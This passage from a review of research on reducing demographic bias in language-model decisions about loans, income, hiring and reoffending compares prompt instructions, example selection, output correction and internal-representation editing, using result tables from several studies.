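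Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions on mortgage applications that gave the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood but not the applicant's race. The first asked for fair decisions that comply with US credit law. The second told the model to use only the applicant's finances and disregard the neighbourhood's characteristics. The third told it to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how much higher three of the models' rejection rates were for the version from the minority neighbourhood, in percentage points averaged over states and groups.

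| | No instruction | Disregard the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The general request for fairness widened Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. Mistral 7B, the fourth model, had a gap close to zero without any instruction, and the examiner role tripled it to 1.8 points.

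The contrast with Claude 2 and GPT-4 Turbo most likely comes from the kind of information the model has to ignore. A ban on racial discrimination clearly applies when the prompt calls an applicant Black, but when the prompt gives only a neighbourhood's income and minority percentage, the model has to infer that these figures can stand in for race. Only the instruction that named the neighbourhood's characteristics cut any gap by half, which fits this explanation, but it did so in just one model.

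Other differences between the studies may have contributed. Agarwal's models were much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also sent every prompt in one fixed chat format instead of the format each model had learned in training, which may have made the instructions less effective. Running the same models with the applicant's race stated would show how much the proxy matters.

A lender can delete the two lines from an application instead of telling the model to disregard them. Deleting them would have closed the gap completely in this experiment, because the two versions of each application differed only in those lines. Real applications contain other proxies, such as the address, that are harder to remove.

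Instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for rejecting people. Without an instruction, the models chose the vague reason "other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of 60 comparisons (four models, five states and three groups). With the general request for fairness, they did so in 35. Llama 3.1 began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods when told to disregard the neighbourhood, although the prompt contained no credit history.

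### Choosing the examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt gives an experimenter more control because its solved examples can show the model how often each group should get a favourable answer. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tried few-shot prompts with GPT-3.5, using 50 randomly chosen examples. They also reversed the answer in every example, labelling high earners as low earners and vice versa. Finally, they trained the model further on the full set of records.

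All gaps below are in percentage points, and a plus sign means that the usually disadvantaged group came out ahead.

| | Adult, group gap by sex | Adult, equal-opportunity gap by sex | COMPAS, group gap by race | COMPAS, equal-opportunity gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −39.9 | −48.3 | −42.3 | −33.4 |
| 50 examples | −25.7 | −27.1 | −25.2 | −21.4 |
| 50 examples with wrong answers | −14.8 | +3.7 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
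| Further training | −19.0 | −7.1 | −19.3 | −14.8 |

Correct examples narrowed the sex and race gaps about equally. On Adult, they also made the model slightly more accurate for men, but on COMPAS its accuracy fell by about two points.

Wrong answers narrowed the gaps further but sharply reduced accuracy. On Adult, accuracy fell from 90% to 68% for women and from 74% to 61% for men. On COMPAS, it fell to 48% for Black defendants and 41% for others, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. On German Credit, where the original gaps were near zero because GPT-3.5 approved almost everyone, the wrong answers produced an equal-opportunity gap of 17 points in women's favour. Further training worked better on Adult. It nearly removed the amount by which the predicted gap between men and women exceeded the real income difference, and it raised accuracy for both sexes.

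Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2025), looked for ways to equalise the shares of men and women who receive the favourable prediction. They began with handwritten instructions, such as telling the model to ignore sex or to label women as high earners slightly more often than men. No single instruction worked for all four models they tried, so they turned to more systematic methods:

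- **Optimised instructions.** A language model proposes a fairness instruction, sees how the shares for men and women turned out, and writes a new one. It repeats this 100 times.
- **Chosen examples.** For each person, the researchers find similar people of the same sex and control how many of them carry the favourable answer. Women can then see more favourable examples than men. The answers come from the model's own earlier predictions, so this needs no real outcomes.
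- **Soft prompts.** The researchers replace part of the prompt with 50 lists of numbers and adjust these numerically, adding a penalty for any difference between the sexes. This requires access to the inside of the model.

They measured the lower group's share divided by the higher group's share, as in the four-fifths rule. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| | Adult, right answers | Adult, ratio | ACSIncome, right answers | ACSIncome, ratio |
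|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 83% | 0.36 | 76% | 0.86 |
| Optimised instruction | 81% | 0.55 | 71% | 0.92 |
| Chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 76% | 0.99 |
| Soft prompt | 75% | 0.90 | 75% | 0.85 |

Two other models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, reached ratios above 0.9 on Adult with every method tried on them and lost zero to four points of accuracy.

These ratios are probably too optimistic. The researchers chose the best instruction or mix of examples partly by its ratio, and then reported that ratio for the same people. With 36 mixes to choose from, some would look good by luck. During this selection, they measured accuracy on only 50 people, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

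Equalizing the shares can also worsen other kinds of fairness. In the full Adult records, the share of women who are high earners divided by the share of men who are is 0.36, the same as Mistral's ratio before any remedy. To reach 0.93, the model has to label many more women as high earners than the records contain, or far fewer men. On ACSIncome, the chosen examples made the shares almost equal, but the researchers' measure of equal error rates worsened from 0.89 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Giving men and women different examples also treats them differently because of their sex, which US law generally forbids in hiring and lending.

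A related approach selects examples that reveal little about the sensitive attribute. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested it on models built for tables, not on language models. They trained a separate classifier to predict each person's group and kept only the examples for which its prediction was uncertain. This narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. They also tried removing the linear correlation between each entry and the attribute, but a complex model can still infer the attribute from the patterns that remain.

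### Adjusting the answers afterwards

An organisation can also correct the model's answers instead of changing the prompt. In the simplest version, the model corrects its own answers. Cherepanova's team had Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet predict for 40 people at a time, compare the shares for men and women, and change some answers if the shares differed by more than 15 points. On Adult, Claude's ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.98, but its accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On a task about public health insurance, the ratio fell for both models. The method can also give two nearly identical people different answers, because each person's answer depends on who else is in the batch.

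Xian and colleagues developed a more principled correction. It works with closed models such as GPT-4o, whose owners reveal the probabilities of possible answers but not the model's inner workings. The records that need a decision don't have to include sex or race. For income and sex, the method has three steps:

1. Remove sex from the record and ask the model for the probability of a high income. Then ask how likely the person is to be a woman if the income is high, and how likely if it is low.
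2. Correct these probabilities using a set of labelled examples with known incomes and sexes.
3. Train a small classifier on the corrected probabilities, with a limit on the gap between groups.

The sensitive attribute is therefore unnecessary for new decisions, but the organisation still needs it for the labelled examples.

An invented case shows how the last step can work. Suppose the model gives someone a 45% chance of a high income. It puts the chance that this person is a woman at 69% if the income is high and 89% if it is low. The overall chance that the person is a woman is then

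0.45 × 0.69 + 0.55 × 0.89 = 0.80

Let p be the chance of a high income and q the chance that the person is a woman. If women make up a third of the population, the most accurate rule that keeps the two shares within a chosen distance predicts a high income when

2p − 1 + λ × (q / (1/3) − (1 − q) / (2/3)) > 0

λ controls the strength of the correction. At λ = 0 the rule is the usual cut-off of one half, and training raises λ until the gap is small enough. With λ = 0.1, the person in the example gets −0.10 + 0.21 = 0.11, so the rule predicts a high income. Someone with the same 45% chance of a high income but only a 10% chance of being a woman gets −0.10 − 0.105 = −0.205, so the rule predicts a low income. The effective cut-off is about 40% for the first person and 55% for the second.

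The rule sets the cut-off by how closely a record resembles a typical woman's, so a woman whose record looks more like a man's faces the higher cut-off. An employer or lender in the United States would also struggle to defend the rule, because it amounts to using separate cut-offs by estimated sex.

Xian's team tested the framework with four language models on five datasets. Leaving out the guesses about group membership made the results worse in nearly all cases. COMPAS was an exception, apparently because the records contained too little information for the models to tell Black and white defendants apart. Even after correction, the guesses about race were right only about 66% of the time, weighting both groups equally, compared with 50% by chance. On Adult, where entries such as "wife" reveal sex, the guesses were useful. The method therefore has more information about group membership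 when the record contains strong proxies, which are often what caused the gap.

### Editing the model's internal representations

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether fairness instructions still work in a more realistic hiring task. Earlier experiments had given models a résumé and a short question. Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture taken from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

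With these additions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared in models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Instructions that had eliminated bias in the simple task no longer did so. One possible reason is that the strict limit puts more candidates near the cut-off, where a small preference can change the decision. An employer therefore can't assume that an instruction that passed a simple audit will work in its own hiring system.

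Their own remedy changes the numbers inside the model while it processes an application. As in the steering experiments, they first find the direction from one group's average internal representation to the other's. They then move every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

new representation = v − (v · u)u + (m · u)u

Here v is the original representation, u is the direction scaled to length one, and m is the point halfway between the two averages. The first subtraction removes the applicant's position along the direction, and the last term gives everyone the same neutral position. If the averages for men and women were at −2 and +2, applicants at 1.7 and −2.3 would both move to 0.

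The method reduced the gaps by race and gender to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point, with little loss of general ability. The directions it used came from a simple artificial dataset but still worked with the realistic prompts. It also worked when the applicant's college, rather than their name, hinted at their race.

However, this method needs access to the model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to open models such as Gemma and Mistral. It also needs a separate direction for each attribute, and they tested only race and gender. Because it targets the model's reaction to an attribute, it would not equalise outcomes for groups whose qualifications differ.

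### Conventional remedies against those for language models

Li and colleagues compared eight conventional remedies with eight for language models on six tasks, each pairing a dataset with an attribute. Besides Adult and COMPAS, they used records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan to predict who would fail to pay.

Three of the eight conventional remedies alter the training data, for instance by weakening the correlation between sex and the other entries. One penalises a classifier during training if a second model can predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's predictions. Two adjust the predictions afterwards, and two combine several classifiers. The researchers applied all eight to the same four kinds of ordinary classifier as before.

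Each language-model remedy is a way of choosing the 16 solved examples in GPT-4o mini's prompt. Some select examples at random, use wrong answers, or fix the mix of groups and outcomes. The most elaborate try many sets of examples, keep those with the best fairness and accuracy, and recombine them. The table gives the average group gap, in percentage points, before and after the eight remedies of each kind.

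| | Ordinary classifiers, before | After | GPT-4o mini, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 18.1 | 10.8 | 26.2 | 15.4 |
| Income, race | 9.8 | 6.0 | 21.3 | 10.6 |
| Reoffending, sex | 28.4 | 12.7 | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Reoffending, race | 28.7 | 11.6 | 60.8 | 38.9 |
| Card default, sex | 2.1 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Card default, age | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The conventional remedies left a smaller gap on all six tasks. On average, their gaps were 48% to 60% smaller, depending on the fairness measure, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 of 18 comparisons. The conventional remedies were also about 11% more accurate in relative terms.

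The conventional remedies left smaller gaps because GPT-4o mini started with wider ones. In income prediction, both kinds of remedy cut the gap by sex by about 40%, and the language-model remedies cut the gap by race by a larger share than the conventional ones did. An organisation with enough labelled records still gets a better result from an ordinary classifier.

The remedies differed more in their effect on accuracy. The conventional remedies lowered accuracy on income by sex from 85% to 83% and barely changed it on the other datasets. The language-model remedies raised accuracy on income from 77% to 79%, but lowered it on reoffending by race from 64% to 59% and on credit card default from 78% to about 67%.

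The results were similar with more capable models. When GPT-5 predicted income, the remedies narrowed its group gap by sex from 26 to 21 points and halved its equal-opportunity gap, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's group gap by race widened from 15 to 18 points. Examples with wrong answers still worked poorly, reducing GPT-5's accuracy on the race task to 54%.

The averages also obscure the fact that a remedy can narrow one fairness gap while widening another, so anyone choosing a remedy first has to choose a measure of fairness. Penalising a classifier for revealing sex cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes from 18 points to 5. But it widened the equal-opportunity gap, the difference in how often actual high earners of each sex are correctly identified, from 10 points to 22. Because men and women have high incomes at different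 rates, predicting high incomes for nearly equal shares of each requires different error rates. Adjusting the correlations in the training data left a larger gap in predicted shares, 13 points, but an equal-opportunity gap of only 3.

Further training gave the language models their best results. It made GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B fairer than chosen examples did in 72% of comparisons, but never significantly fairer than ordinary classifiers with conventional remedies. Adding a conventional change to the data narrowed the gaps by about another 40%. In one case, GPT-4o mini's gap between the sexes in income prediction fell to 1.7 points, but this was again misleading because its other scores imply that it found only about 15% of high earners.

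### How balanced test sets flattered the remedies

Earlier studies had reported better results for language-model remedies, often on balanced test sets, so Li's team also tested the remedies on the balanced and random samples of 512 people from Adult described earlier. The group gap was 138% larger on the random samples than on the balanced ones, the equal-opportunity gap was 50% larger and the average odds difference was 36% larger.

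The results by attribute suggest that these three increases have different causes. The table shows the average gaps, in percentage points, after the eight language-model remedies, and the results from the full test set of about 9,000 people.

| | Balanced, 512 people | Random, 512 people | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group gap, sex | 6.5 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Group gap, race | 4.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
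| Equal-opportunity gap, sex | 8.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Equal-opportunity gap, race | 7.6 | 16.2 | 7.0 |

The group gaps by sex and race are more than twice as large in the random sample and the full test set as in the balanced sets, so balanced sets make them look too small. As expected, the equal-opportunity gap by sex hardly depends on the balance. The equal-opportunity gap by race doubles in the random sample but returns to 7 points in the full test set, which has the same mix of people as the random sample. Most of that increase is probably noise, because the random samples contain so few high earners who aren't white.

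### Sex, race and age compared

The remedies worked about equally well on sex and race when predicting income, but when predicting reoffending, the language model's gap by race was much harder to reduce. GPT-4o mini began with a gap of 61 points by race and 24 by sex. A balanced mix of examples, half from the disadvantaged group and half with the favourable outcome, reduced the gap by sex to 1.5 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The same mix reduced the gap by race only to 55 points.

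Further training alone didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o mini still had a racial gap of 43 points, compared with 29 for ordinary classifiers without any remedy. Weakening the correlation between race and the rest of the training data before further training reduced the gap to 12 points, with hardly any loss in prediction quality. The racial gap could therefore be reduced, but mainly by changing the training data.

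The examples widened GPT-4o mini's age gap from 1.8 points to 6.8, but the original gap was small because the model predicted payment for roughly 93% of customers, which left little room for age groups to differ. About 78% of customers paid, and the model was right 78% of the time, so it did no better than if it had predicted payment for everyone and could barely tell good risks from bad ones. With examples, it predicted payment for about 64% and recognised far more of the people who would default.

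The conventional remedies cut the age gap by about a third, compared with 40% to 55% for sex and 39% to 60% for race. Changing the training data before further training reduced GPT-4o mini's age gap only from 5.7 points to about 5.2. These gaps are small and come from a single dataset, so they don't establish that age is harder to correct in general. Tamkin's questions varied age and included job offers, but the published results for the instructions combine all 70 kinds of decision, so they don't show how much the instructions helped older job applicants. None of these experiments tested whether a remedy reduces the penalty for disclosing a disability.
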